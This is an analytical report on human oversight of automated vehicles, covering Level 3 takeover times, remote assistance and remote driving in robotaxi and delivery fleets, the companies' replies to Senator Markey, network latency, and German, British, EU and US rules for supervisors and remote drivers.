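A fast takeover can also be a poor one, which is the main weakness of takeover time as a measure. Many of the studies stopped timing when the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without having seen the truck in the next lane. Several experiments found that people with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered violently. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the quality of takeovers, so their figure of 2.72 seconds is weak evidence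 of when a person drives well again. To measure that, researchers need to record what happens after the first input, such as how hard the driver brakes and how close the car comes to a collision.

Later work can blur this distinction. Liang (2025) credits the meta-analysis with showing that more time generally improves takeover performance, but the meta-analysis takes that finding from Radlmayr and Bengler's earlier review of 11 studies. They considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds was adequate. Regulation 157 is consistent with both reviews, though reviews this small can't establish that ten seconds is safe.

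Results may be worse on real roads. An average hides the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash, and the published averages leave out participants who never responded. Most studies also put the same people through several conditions, and practice makes people faster, whereas a private driver might go months between real requests. Simulators may instead make people slower, because they are in no danger and have less reason to be quick. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time allowance from their data.

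### Carmakers are withdrawing Level 3

Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first to sell Level 3 cars in Europe. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report from November 2026, describes both companies as leaving Level 3 for the time being. BMW does not offer its system on the facelifted 7 Series. The company cites weak demand but is continuing development, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). In the United States, Mercedes has dropped Level 3 from its new cars because the system proved too limited for real conditions, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*, a Ukrainian news report.

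A third company, Stellantis, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready for use, but shelved it before selling it because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. This account comes from 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report on the European retreat from Level 3. The report also cites the analysts Mobility Global, who think Level 3 works in too few places, costs too much and gets too little use.

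When the driver may look away, the manufacturer takes on some of the responsibility, so it has to pay for backup hardware and for testing many rare situations. To keep that manageable, it restricts the system to certain roads and conditions. The buyer then pays a high price for something that is rarely available. Weak demand may mean that people don't want to look away from the road, or only that they don't want to pay so much to do it occasionally, and sales so far don't show which.

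Mercedes is focusing on MB.Drive Assist Pro, which covers more situations but needs constant supervision. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, describes it as a "Level 2++" system, which is Level 2 in SAE's terms. The retreat from Level 3 therefore means drivers must watch the road again, with the attention problems that brings, in cars that give them less and less to do.

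The European retreat is weak evidence about what buyers in Japan and China will be offered, because Level 3 has developed separately in those countries. Honda leased about a hundred Legend sedans with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in Japan from 2021, and China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025.

A delivery company probably loses little by not having Level 3. It would still pay for a driver in every van, and the driver would have to stay belted in the seat, so they couldn't sort parcels in the back. The system would work only on the highway part of the route, where the driver could do some paperwork on the built-in screen.

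### A fallback-ready user at a desk

Level 3 would save more labor if the fallback-ready user did not have to be in the van. Since 2021, J3016 has allowed that user to be remote. In SAE International's example, a driverless Level 3 vehicle reaches a crash scene where emergency workers are redirecting traffic. The vehicle requests a takeover, and the remote user drives it through the scene over a wireless link. This seems workable, at least if the vehicle can slow down or wait while the user studies the scene.

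A burst tire is harder, because the remote user can't feel the van lurch. They might see the camera picture jerk, but a Level 3 user doesn't have to be watching. A pressure sensor could alert them to a burst tire, but alerts can't fully replace a person's general sense that something is wrong, because they cover only the faults that engineers anticipated. SAE's example of a failure that the automated system may not be monitoring is a broken suspension part. A company could add motion sensors and microphones to catch more of these faults, but it would have to test whether the remote user notices them in time.

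Even a prompt alert may come too late. At 50 km/h, a van travels 39 meters in the 2.80 seconds that people took on average to take over in the Level 3 experiments, and someone has to keep a van with a burst tire under control from the first moment. The remote user also has to cope with network delay, and may first need to work out which van sent the alert and where it is. Remote staff could have some advantages over a private driver, though, because they would get regular practice and their employer could keep phones off the desk. They would also be looking at screens, much like the participants in the simulator studies. But those participants had been sitting in the simulated car throughout, so they probably took over faster than someone who joins a trip halfway would.

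The van should handle the burst tire itself, as Wendling's principle implies and Regulation 157 permits. However, the regulation does not provide for a remote user, because the systems it covers can switch on only when a belted driver is in the seat.

Even a van that can handle a burst tire alone may face other failures when no one is able to take over. The wireless link may fail at the same moment as the automated system, or two vans may call the same remote worker at once. If the van can always bring itself to a stable stop in such cases, it performs its own fallback and belongs at Level 4, where the remote worker doesn't need to respond quickly. If it can't, the company needs someone free to respond to each van at all times, and some failures will still happen too fast for that person to respond. A company offered a driverless Level 3 van should therefore ask the supplier what the van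 does when nobody responds to its request to take over.

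## Level 4: what people still do when the vehicle can stop itself safely

A Level 4 vehicle has to stay safe within its operating domain even if nobody responds when it needs help. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines Level 4 as automated driving "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". People can still intervene, and in working fleets they do, but designers cannot rely on them for safety.

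Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, requires a truck to remain safe if it requests assistance and nobody responds, whatever the reason. Interiano (2026), writing for the company in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave pulling off the freeway as an example.

Level 4 does not require a vehicle to finish its trip, so a van can stop behind a fallen branch, wait an hour for advice and still qualify. But a stopped vehicle can do harm without crashing. Waymo's robotaxis have delayed emergency responders and worsened large traffic jams, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026). The federal bill it describes, introduced in July 2026, would create standard procedures for driverless vehicles that meet emergency crews.

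The rule also covers only what happens while the vehicle is driving. Someone still has to check beforehand that the vehicle is roadworthy, and a mechanic who installs a brake badly can make a Level 4 van dangerous without intervening in a trip.

### The work that remains

SAE International groups most of the remaining work under "fleet operations". The table lists this work by job. The last column is mostly inferred from the Level 4 rule.

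| Work | What people do | If nobody is free to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Check that the vehicle is ready, switch on the automated driving system, authorize trips | The vehicle stays at the depot |
| Remote assistance | Answer the vehicle's requests for information or advice | The vehicle waits or finds a place to stop, perhaps in the way of traffic |
| Emergency response | Deal with crashes, police, firefighters and anyone on board | Responders have to manage the vehicle without the company's help |
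| Recovery on site | Drive, repair or tow a stranded vehicle | The vehicle stays where it stopped |
| Cleaning and inspection | Clean the vehicle, look for damage, carry out maintenance | The vehicle should stay out of service |

Waymo gives the second and third jobs to different people. Its ordinary remote assistance agents answer requests from vehicles. A more senior Event Response Team handles collisions, talks to police and riders, collects data for regulators and arranges towing.

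Some of this work has little to do with driving. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found human feces and worse in the back seat. Parcel van operators avoid both problems, though people may still have to load the vans and clean up after leaking packages.

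### One request for assistance

Suppose a driverless parcel van reaches roadworks where cones narrow two lanes to one. Passing cars have knocked over some of the cones, and the van's software can't tell with enough confidence which lane is closed. Andrew Miller (2026) uses much the same example to defend remote assistance in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*. The sequence below combines accounts from several companies, so it may not match exactly how any one of them works.

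The van's low confidence is what the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) calls the trigger. Aurora and Waymo both cite the consortium's best practice. The van slows down or stops. Motional, another robotaxi company, says its vehicles are typically stationary or moving very slowly at this point. Waymo's vehicles may keep driving, because they also request extra information about situations they could handle alone.

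Next, the van sends a question along with its camera images. The question can be as narrow as whether the left lane is open. A Motional vehicle also sends a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace.

Software passes the request to someone who is free and qualified to answer it. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Tesla's staff can't connect to a car until the software assigns them one.

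The assistant sees the street through the van's cameras, notices other cars using the left lane, and answers that the lane is open or suggests a path through it. At Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, the assistant also sees what maneuver the vehicle has planned. Waymo says the time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" on average, but does not give a number.

Before the van moves, it checks the answer against what its sensors currently detect. Waymo cites a video in which one of its vehicles delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, has its system block expired commands, which should stop a very late answer from taking effect. If the path is clear, the van drives itself through the roadworks and the assistant moves on to another vehicle's request.

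A van's request for help sometimes goes unanswered, but often the van doesn't need an answer. According to Waymo, its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. A van that can't resolve the problem itself stays where it is or looks for a safer place to stop. If the connection fails, Waymo's vehicles can keep driving until they find somewhere suitable to pull over, while Motional's make a controlled stop. Motional may then send someone to the vehicle. Zoox tries to prevent long queues by putting fewer robotaxis into service when its assistants are too busy.

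The van is an unsupervised vehicle because nobody in this sequence has to watch it between requests. Zoox says that its staff "monitor" the fleet but become involved with a vehicle's driving only after it requests help.

### When the answer is wrong

The vehicle's own check should be good at catching answers that have gone out of date. It is probably much worse at catching answers that were wrong from the start, because the vehicle asked for help with something it couldn't judge itself. A van can detect a cyclist in its path whatever advice it receives. But if it asked because it couldn't tell whether a traffic light was red, it has little basis for rejecting the answer "green".

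*All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, describes how a remote assistant in San Francisco told a Waymo robotaxi that a red light was green. The robotaxi entered the intersection, which led to a mishap involving a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously injured. In Austin, a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The Level 4 rule covers only what happens when the vehicle gets no answer, so a vehicle that is safe in that situation may still be unsafe when an assistant gives it a wrong answer.

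Remote assistance also can't help a vehicle that doesn't request it. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle fails to detect that it is in a situation it can't handle. For example, vehicles from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete.

### Remote driving

Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver does at least part of the watching and responding, and can override the automated system's steering and speed. The vehicle carries on or waits if an assistant's screen freezes, but a remote driver's frozen screen may leave the road unwatched unless the vehicle has a safeguard.

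Of the seven companies Senator Edward Markey questioned in 2026, only Tesla said that its staff may drive vehicles remotely. They can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The system must also confirm that the connection is good enough before it accepts commands.

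Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it for vehicles that stop partly in a lane of a high-speed road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the vehicle to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Only this team can move a stopped vehicle with the 2 mph tool, but ordinary agents can get one going again by suggesting a path, which the vehicle then drives itself. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) was therefore too broad in reporting that only this team could move a stopped vehicle.

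Whether the 2 mph tool counts as remote driving depends on who watches for obstacles during the move, which Waymo didn't specify in its letter to Markey. The low speed doesn't rule out remote driving, because parking a car with a key fob can also count.

Other operators rely on remote driving more openly. Miller writes that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, two Chinese robotaxi companies, employ remote operators who can drive the vehicles. *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, from the British standards body BSI, covers slower vehicles on fixed routes, including those that carry goods. It provides for remote monitoring, remote assistance and, "under very limited conditions", remote driving.

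Remote driving is better suited to rescuing a vehicle than to preventing a crash. Koopman estimates that a person who joins a chaotic scene remotely might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it and respond. A van at 50 km/h travels 625 meters in 45 seconds.

### Waymo's staffing in February 2026

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that approximately 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of February 17, including the Event Response Team. They supported 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. This gives some rough ratios:

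- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents = about 43 vehicles per agent on duty
- 70 agents × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 agent-hours
- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours = about 340 miles per agent-hour
- 400,000 rides ÷ 11,760 agent-hours = about 34 rides per agent-hour

A supervision ratio counts only vehicles in service, but the figure of 43 also includes the part of Waymo's fleet that is always charging or at a depot. If a third of the vehicles were out of service, the ratio would be about 29. On the other hand, some of the 70 people deal with crashes and police, so fewer than 70 are available for ordinary requests.

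These numbers support Waymo's claim that nobody drives or continuously watches its vehicles from a distance. Agents have at most about 106 seconds for each ride, even if they never pause.

The published figures don't show how often the vehicles request help, because an agent on duty may be busy or idle. If agents spend half their time answering requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, each agent gives 60 answers an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles that the fleet drives. If they instead spend a tenth of their time on answers that take two minutes each, each agent gives three an hour, or one for every 113 miles. Both cases fit the published figures, although the first rate is 20 times the second. Waymo's vehicles also resolve most requests before anyone answers, so they must send many more requests than the agents answer.

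### What the companies told Markey

To get the missing number, Senator Markey (2026), a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote on February 3 to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote assistance sessions occurred, for instance per mile or per trip, and in what share of them a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on March 31, reports that all seven companies replied but none disclosed its rate. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly and that comparisons between companies could be misleading without a standard definition.

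It seems better for companies to publish the rate of help requests, with a clear definition and crash figures beside it, than to keep it secret. The definition matters because, as May Mobility points out, a company whose vehicles request second opinions about easy situations would look worse than one whose vehicles request help only when stuck. The crash figures matter because, as Koopman warns, pressure to reduce requests could make vehicles less safe, since the easiest way to reduce them is to let the vehicle guess.

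Two companies gave partial information. Waymo said that its requests per mile had fallen materially over time. Motional said that help with unusual static obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. This suggests that its vehicles have become better at getting around such obstacles, but the total number of requests could have risen or fallen, because these figures are only shares.

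Markey's letter to Waymo also mentions an older discrepancy. Waymo publicly reported 21 disengagements in over 600,000 miles for 2020, but in 2021 an anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly described having to "disengage" the system and intervene about 30 times a day. The two figures may cover different events, and one person's recollection is weak evidence, especially about a system that has changed so much since. Still, the discrepancy shows how much such figures depend on what a company counts as an intervention.

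**Overseas staff.** About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The other six companies use only US staff. Waymo requires its overseas agents to hold a license that the Philippine authorities recognize, and trains them on the road rules of the places where its vehicles drive. The whole Event Response Team is in the United States.

Markey objects that these agents may not know US traffic law, that foreign data-protection rules may apply to them, and that hostile actors could seize an overseas center. Waymo replies that its vehicles can refuse unsafe guidance. That addresses the risk of a hostile takeover better than the risk of agents not knowing the law, because an agent who doesn't know when it is illegal to pass a school bus may give a wrong answer that seems plausible. A US license would be some evidence that an agent knows the law, though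 a test on the specific questions agents handle would be more useful. Waymo says it runs such tests, but it published no error rates for either group.

Assistants' working hours vary widely between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row. Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work a day. May Mobility's do just under seven, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Answering occasional requests may be less tiring than watching a road all day, but the companies gave no figures on whether mistakes become more common late in a shift.

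After publishing the report, Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

### How far a vehicle travels during the delay

Network delay, or latency, is the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. The companies gave one-way delays, some in their letters and others in later correspondence with Markey's office. The distances in the table are for a vehicle moving at constant speed.

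| Company and connection | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motional, person to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m | 2.8–3.9 m |
| Waymo, US centers (median) | 150 ms | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Waymo, overseas centers (median) | 250 ms | 3.5 m | 6.9 m |
| Motional, vehicle to person | 300 ms | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
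| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.6 m | 9.3 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. In Tesla's case this is a significant gap, because delay matters most for remote driving.

Network delay is usually the smaller part of the wait for remote assistance. If an answer takes five seconds, the round trip takes 0.5 seconds of that over Waymo's overseas connection, or 0.3 seconds over its US one. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 28 meters in those five seconds, so the assistant's picture of the street is out of date with either connection, and the vehicle has to check again before it moves.

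At Level 4, a vehicle in sudden danger has to brake or swerve without help. A person who needs several seconds to answer would be too late even over an instant connection. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts in such an emergency, which would be a strong objection if the vehicle relied on a person to respond.

Light in an optical fiber takes about 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 km between California and the Philippines, which is about half of the extra 100 milliseconds on the overseas connection. Waymo therefore plays down physical distance a little too much when it points out that its US centers have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart.

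In remote driving, the delays in both directions add up, because the driver reacts to a delayed picture and the command then takes time to reach the car. With 300 milliseconds each way, a car at Tesla's 10 mph limit travels 2.7 meters before even an instant reaction could take effect, and at 50 km/h it would travel 8.3 meters.

Markey cites a study of remote driving which found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance, but his office acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Averages and medians are also a poor guide to the longest delays, as May Mobility's range shows.

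### Are remote assistants drivers?

Koopman argues that remote assistants are driving, at least whenever their answers affect how the vehicle moves. He makes this case in most detail in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, written in early February 2026. In his view, someone who tells a vehicle the color of a traffic light is completing part of the driving task. Waymo had described the assistant's contribution as "just one additional input", and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a Waymo vehicle may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help and then return to Level 4.

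He also complained that Waymo had avoided denying that its assistants were drivers. Waymo denied it two weeks later, in its February 17 letter to Markey. The company wrote that it does not use remote drivers, that agents give advice only when the vehicle requests it, and that the vehicle can reject the advice. Miller takes a similar view and compares the assistants to air traffic controllers, who guide planes without flying them.

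Parts of J3016 seem to support Koopman's view. It includes recognizing and classifying objects and events in the driving task, and it defines a driver as anyone who performs "part or all" of that task in real time. Reading a traffic light for a vehicle seems to be part of that task.

But SAE International's example of the empty bag is hard to distinguish from the traffic light case. In both, a person identifies what the cameras show and the vehicle acts on the answer, yet the standard counts the bag example as remote assistance. Under the same standard, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign does not become a remote driver of the automated vehicles that detect the message. Supplying a fact that the vehicle acts on is evidently not enough to make someone a remote driver. A remote driver can also overrule the automated system's steering and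 speed, which Waymo says its agents cannot do.

The Level 2 suggestion fits even less well, although J3016 does allow the level to change during a trip, as Koopman says. A Level 2 driver must supervise the system throughout and be able to take over immediately, but a Waymo agent sees the vehicle only after it sends a request and cannot brake it. A vehicle at Level 2 during a request would therefore have no functioning driver.

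Under J3016's wording, Waymo is right to call the process it describes remote assistance. Ordinary requests also appear to meet the stricter definition in BSI (2023), which also excludes "immediate safety critical interventions". This conclusion depends on Waymo's description being accurate. The certification company TÜV SÜD provided some outside support for that description in 2025, when its audit confirmed that the program followed AVSC's best practice.

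Meeting these definitions is a limited achievement, though, because the industry helped write them. Aurora says it led the work on AVSC's. Wendling, chair of the J3016 committee, told SAE International that the distinction was especially important to companies developing driverless vehicles for cities.

Koopman's argument is more persuasive as a claim about safety than as a reading of the standard. In the San Francisco case, a person's answer sent a vehicle through a red light, and calling that person an assistant doesn't make it any less dangerous. Koopman does not want assistants to take the blame for every crash, and doubts that blaming "semi-disposable" workers would improve road safety. He worries that companies might use the word "assistant" to avoid questions about training, licensing and accountability. Regulators could set requirements for all three without first deciding whether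 assistants are drivers.

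## What the law requires of people who oversee driverless vehicles and delivery robots

Under German law, someone who steers a driverless van remotely is its driver and has a driver's duties, while someone who approves a maneuver for the van is a "technical supervisor" rather than its driver. This settles, for Germany, the question on which Koopman and Waymo disagree. The law requires different qualifications for the two jobs and treats the people who do them differently after a crash.

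Germany and Britain have unusually detailed rules, but by 2026 neither had much experience applying them. American and Asian rules tend to be shorter and to change often, so the ones below are dated, and a company should check for later amendments before relying on them.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out the main requirements. The vehicle must be able to drive in its approved area without constant monitoring. It must also have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the automated driving system during operation and approve maneuvers.

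If a driverless parcel van stops at roadworks that it can't pass without breaking a traffic rule, it must reach a minimal risk condition, send the supervisor data about the scene and propose maneuvers. The supervisor can approve one or specify another. The van must check the specified maneuver and reject it if it would endanger people. This is close to remote assistance as Waymo describes it, except that here the law requires the vehicle's check.

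The van must also bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio connection, so a long gap in network coverage can stop a German van on a road it could drive alone.

Germany's detailed rules are in the transport ministry's ordinance on Level 4 vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022). To get an operating area approved, the vehicle's keeper (usually the company that runs it) must prove that someone can deactivate the system and approve maneuvers at all times. The authority has to withdraw its approval if this is no longer guaranteed. This requirement goes beyond SAE's definition of Level 4, under which a vehicle has to be safe even when nobody responds.

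The technical supervisor must have:

- a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the vehicle's manufacturer
- a driving license for that class of vehicle
- a record that shows reliability, which rules out anyone with more than three penalty points

An engineering degree helps a supervisor find out why a van has stopped, but it probably doesn't help much in judging whether the van can safely pass a parked truck. The ordinance partly allows for this by letting supervisors use helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train these helpers at least once a year and test them on simulated malfunctions. Helpers who approve maneuvers also need the right driving license.

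The sections on the keeper's and supervisor's duties set no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. If engineers or experienced helpers are hard to hire, the required qualifications may restrict a fleet's growth more than such a limit would.

After a van enters a minimal risk condition and stops, the supervisor must investigate why it did so, and whether it needed to, before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until someone has fixed the defect. If the stopped van endangers or obstructs traffic, the company must remove it immediately and investigate afterwards from the stored data. The removal requirement addresses a problem that SAE's definition leaves open, since a van in a minimal risk condition can still block an ambulance.

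Each day before a trip, the keeper must have the van test-driven and then have its brakes, steering, lights, tires, chassis, sensors and other safety systems checked. If this took ten minutes per van, a fleet of 100 would need almost 17 hours of work every day. Each van also needs a fuller check every 90 days and an official inspection every six months.

German law requires a company to show that it monitors a test vehicle at all times, with a technical supervisor on site.

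Under German law, liability falls mainly on the keeper, who must pay for damage caused by the vehicle's operation even when not at fault. A technical defect is generally no excuse. Injured people can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, and the limit for personal injury is €10 million, twice the usual amount. The technical supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. The law presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but this presumption does not apply to the supervisor.

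An insurer that has paid can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that such claims often fail because software errors are hard to prove. A new EU directive should help somewhat by treating software as a product and easing the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026.

No vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit as of April 27, 2026, although many cities had test projects. The ordinance is therefore good evidence of what a careful regulator thought necessary, but weak evidence about whether these requirements make vehicles safer.

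### Germany's remote drivers

Since December 1, 2025, Germany has also had rules for remote driving, in the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). They cover cars, vans, trucks and buses, and expire at the end of November 2030.

The remote driver counts as the vehicle's driver while steering it or required to steer it. The presumption of fault should therefore apply to them, and the keeper's insurance has to cover their liability. Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held a European license of the right class for three years, and meet the health standards for drivers who carry passengers. They also need training on topics including network delay, motion sickness from screens, and handing control back and forth.

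German law also requires remote drivers to work in Germany and be employed by the vehicle's keeper. A company therefore couldn't have people drive its vehicles in Germany from a center in the Philippines, where Waymo has remote assistants. The employment rule may matter more to a small delivery company, because it prevents the company from sharing a pool of remote drivers with other firms.

In Germany, a remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, must follow the ordinary rules on driving hours and rest, and may not transport dangerous goods. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's summary, adds that the top speed is 80 km/h and that remote driving will probably be less useful for long-distance freight because it is restricted to approved areas.

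The rule on delay is the most precise part of the ordinance. It adds the time from the camera to the driver's screen to the time from the driver's controls to the vehicle's steering or brakes. Normally, the total may not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the system has to calculate a lower speed at which the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

lower speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ actual delay in seconds

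At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 2.78 meters during a delay of 0.2 seconds, the normal limit. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h so that the vehicle still covers only 2.78 meters during the delay. A driver traveling at 80 km/h would have to slow to 64 km/h. A round trip over Waymo's US connection takes about 0.3 seconds, not counting the time cameras and screens add, so it would exceed the normal limit.

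This keeps only one distance constant. The driver still needs time to notice a hazard and react, and the vehicle needs room to brake, so the screen must also show the estimated total stopping distance. But one advantage of the rule is that a company and an inspector can both measure whether a vehicle complies.

Each keeper must also commission independent research into how remote driving affects traffic and remote drivers, with yearly interim reports and a final report after 36 months. Some results should arrive before the ordinance expires.

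### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". A van that needs someone to watch it constantly, whether from the driver's seat or a remote desk, is therefore not self-driving under the Act.

The Act provides for two kinds of self-driving feature. One, which resembles Level 3, needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could drive but isn't driving. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, says this person must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. They may use the vehicle's built-in screen but not a phone.

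The user-in-charge commits no offense through the way the vehicle drives itself. This protection ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, even if the person hasn't taken control. However, they remain protected if the offense happens because the vehicle failed to deal safely with their lack of response. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds a takeover may take, whereas UN Regulation 157 allows ten.

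The other kind of feature needs no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator oversees the journey instead. The operator, a company or other legal person, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. An "authorized self-driving entity" is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally, though one company could presumably fill both roles.

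The operator's license covers a journey if, at any point, the feature is engaged or nobody inside is controlling the vehicle. If the parcel van's trip in the earlier example counts as one journey, the license would cover all of it, including the part with the courier at the wheel.

Britain already licenses operators of heavy goods vehicles. The new license will add to that scheme and also cover light vans, so a parcel company could need an operator's license for a driverless van but not for an ordinary one. *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that both operators and self-driving entities will need business insurance on top of motor insurance.

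The government has left the rules for remote staff mostly open. The Department for Transport thinks remote assistance "should not be safety critical" and that the automated system should stay responsible for how the vehicle drives. It accepts that remote driving may be useful at low speeds, for example to move a faulty vehicle to the side of the road. It asked the public what training and working hours remote assistants should have, and what should determine how many vehicles each assistant may support.

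The condition of not being safety-critical is hard to meet if taken literally. The assistant who wrongly told a Waymo robotaxi that a red light was green was performing a safety-critical task, at least once the car accepted the answer. A British regulator would have to either forbid such requests or require the vehicle to be safe even when the answer is wrong.

The Act lets the government investigate by requiring a company to provide information or to arrange for a worker to answer questions, even if the worker has no other connection with the United Kingdom. Britain could therefore investigate an overseas assistance center without banning it. The government can also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorization after a traffic infraction.

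Most of this is not yet in force. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, ministers cannot authorize vehicles until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on a draft closed only on September 9, 2026. The user-in-charge's protection was also not in force when the UK Parliament passed the Act. TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* describes plans for a further consultation on the whole framework in the second half of 2026.

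From January 7, 2027, UK regulations will restrict the marketing of driver-assistance systems as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). This should reduce the kind of confusion that NHTSA blamed partly on the name Autopilot.

### European and UN approval rules

European Union rules mainly govern the vehicle. A 2022 regulation lets manufacturers get approval for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route between two hubs. It also covers automated parking. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste note that, as of May 2026, such approvals were available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

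The regulation allows for vans that people can also drive, but a van must be stationary when it switches between manual and fully automated driving. A courier can therefore park at the edge of a suburb, get out and let the van drive itself, but a driver can't hand over to a Level 4 system while moving along a highway.

The regulation also recognizes a "remote intervention operator", who may help the vehicle but may not drive it. European approval doesn't replace national rules on where and how a vehicle operates. In Germany, the keeper still needs an approved operating area and a technical supervisor.

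The United Nations has been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft that the Department for Transport described in December 2025 set no minimum time for a person to take over. The manufacturer would choose a time and justify it in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Regulation 157, by contrast, fixes the time at ten seconds. Regulators face the same choice between a fixed rule and a safety case when they decide on staffing.

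### The United States

Federal law mostly regulates the vehicle and leaves its operation to the states. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Neither specifies how many remote assistants a company must employ, how it must train them or where they must work. This gap prompted Senator Markey's inquiry. If Congress passed it, the bill introduced in July 2026 on driverless vehicles and emergency crews would fill only a small part of the gap.

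California has regulated remote staff for longer than most states. Its 2018 rules for testing vehicles without a driver require a communication link to a remote operator, who must hold a license for that class of vehicle. The rules exclude vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which rules out heavy trucks but not most parcel vans. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing them with rules that would admit heavy trucks and set qualifications for remote assistants and remote drivers. The replacement is therefore more relevant to truck operators than the 2018 rules.

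From July 2026, a separate California law lets police send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. Emergency responders must also have a way to speak to a remote operator, and companies must direct their vehicles away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official message.

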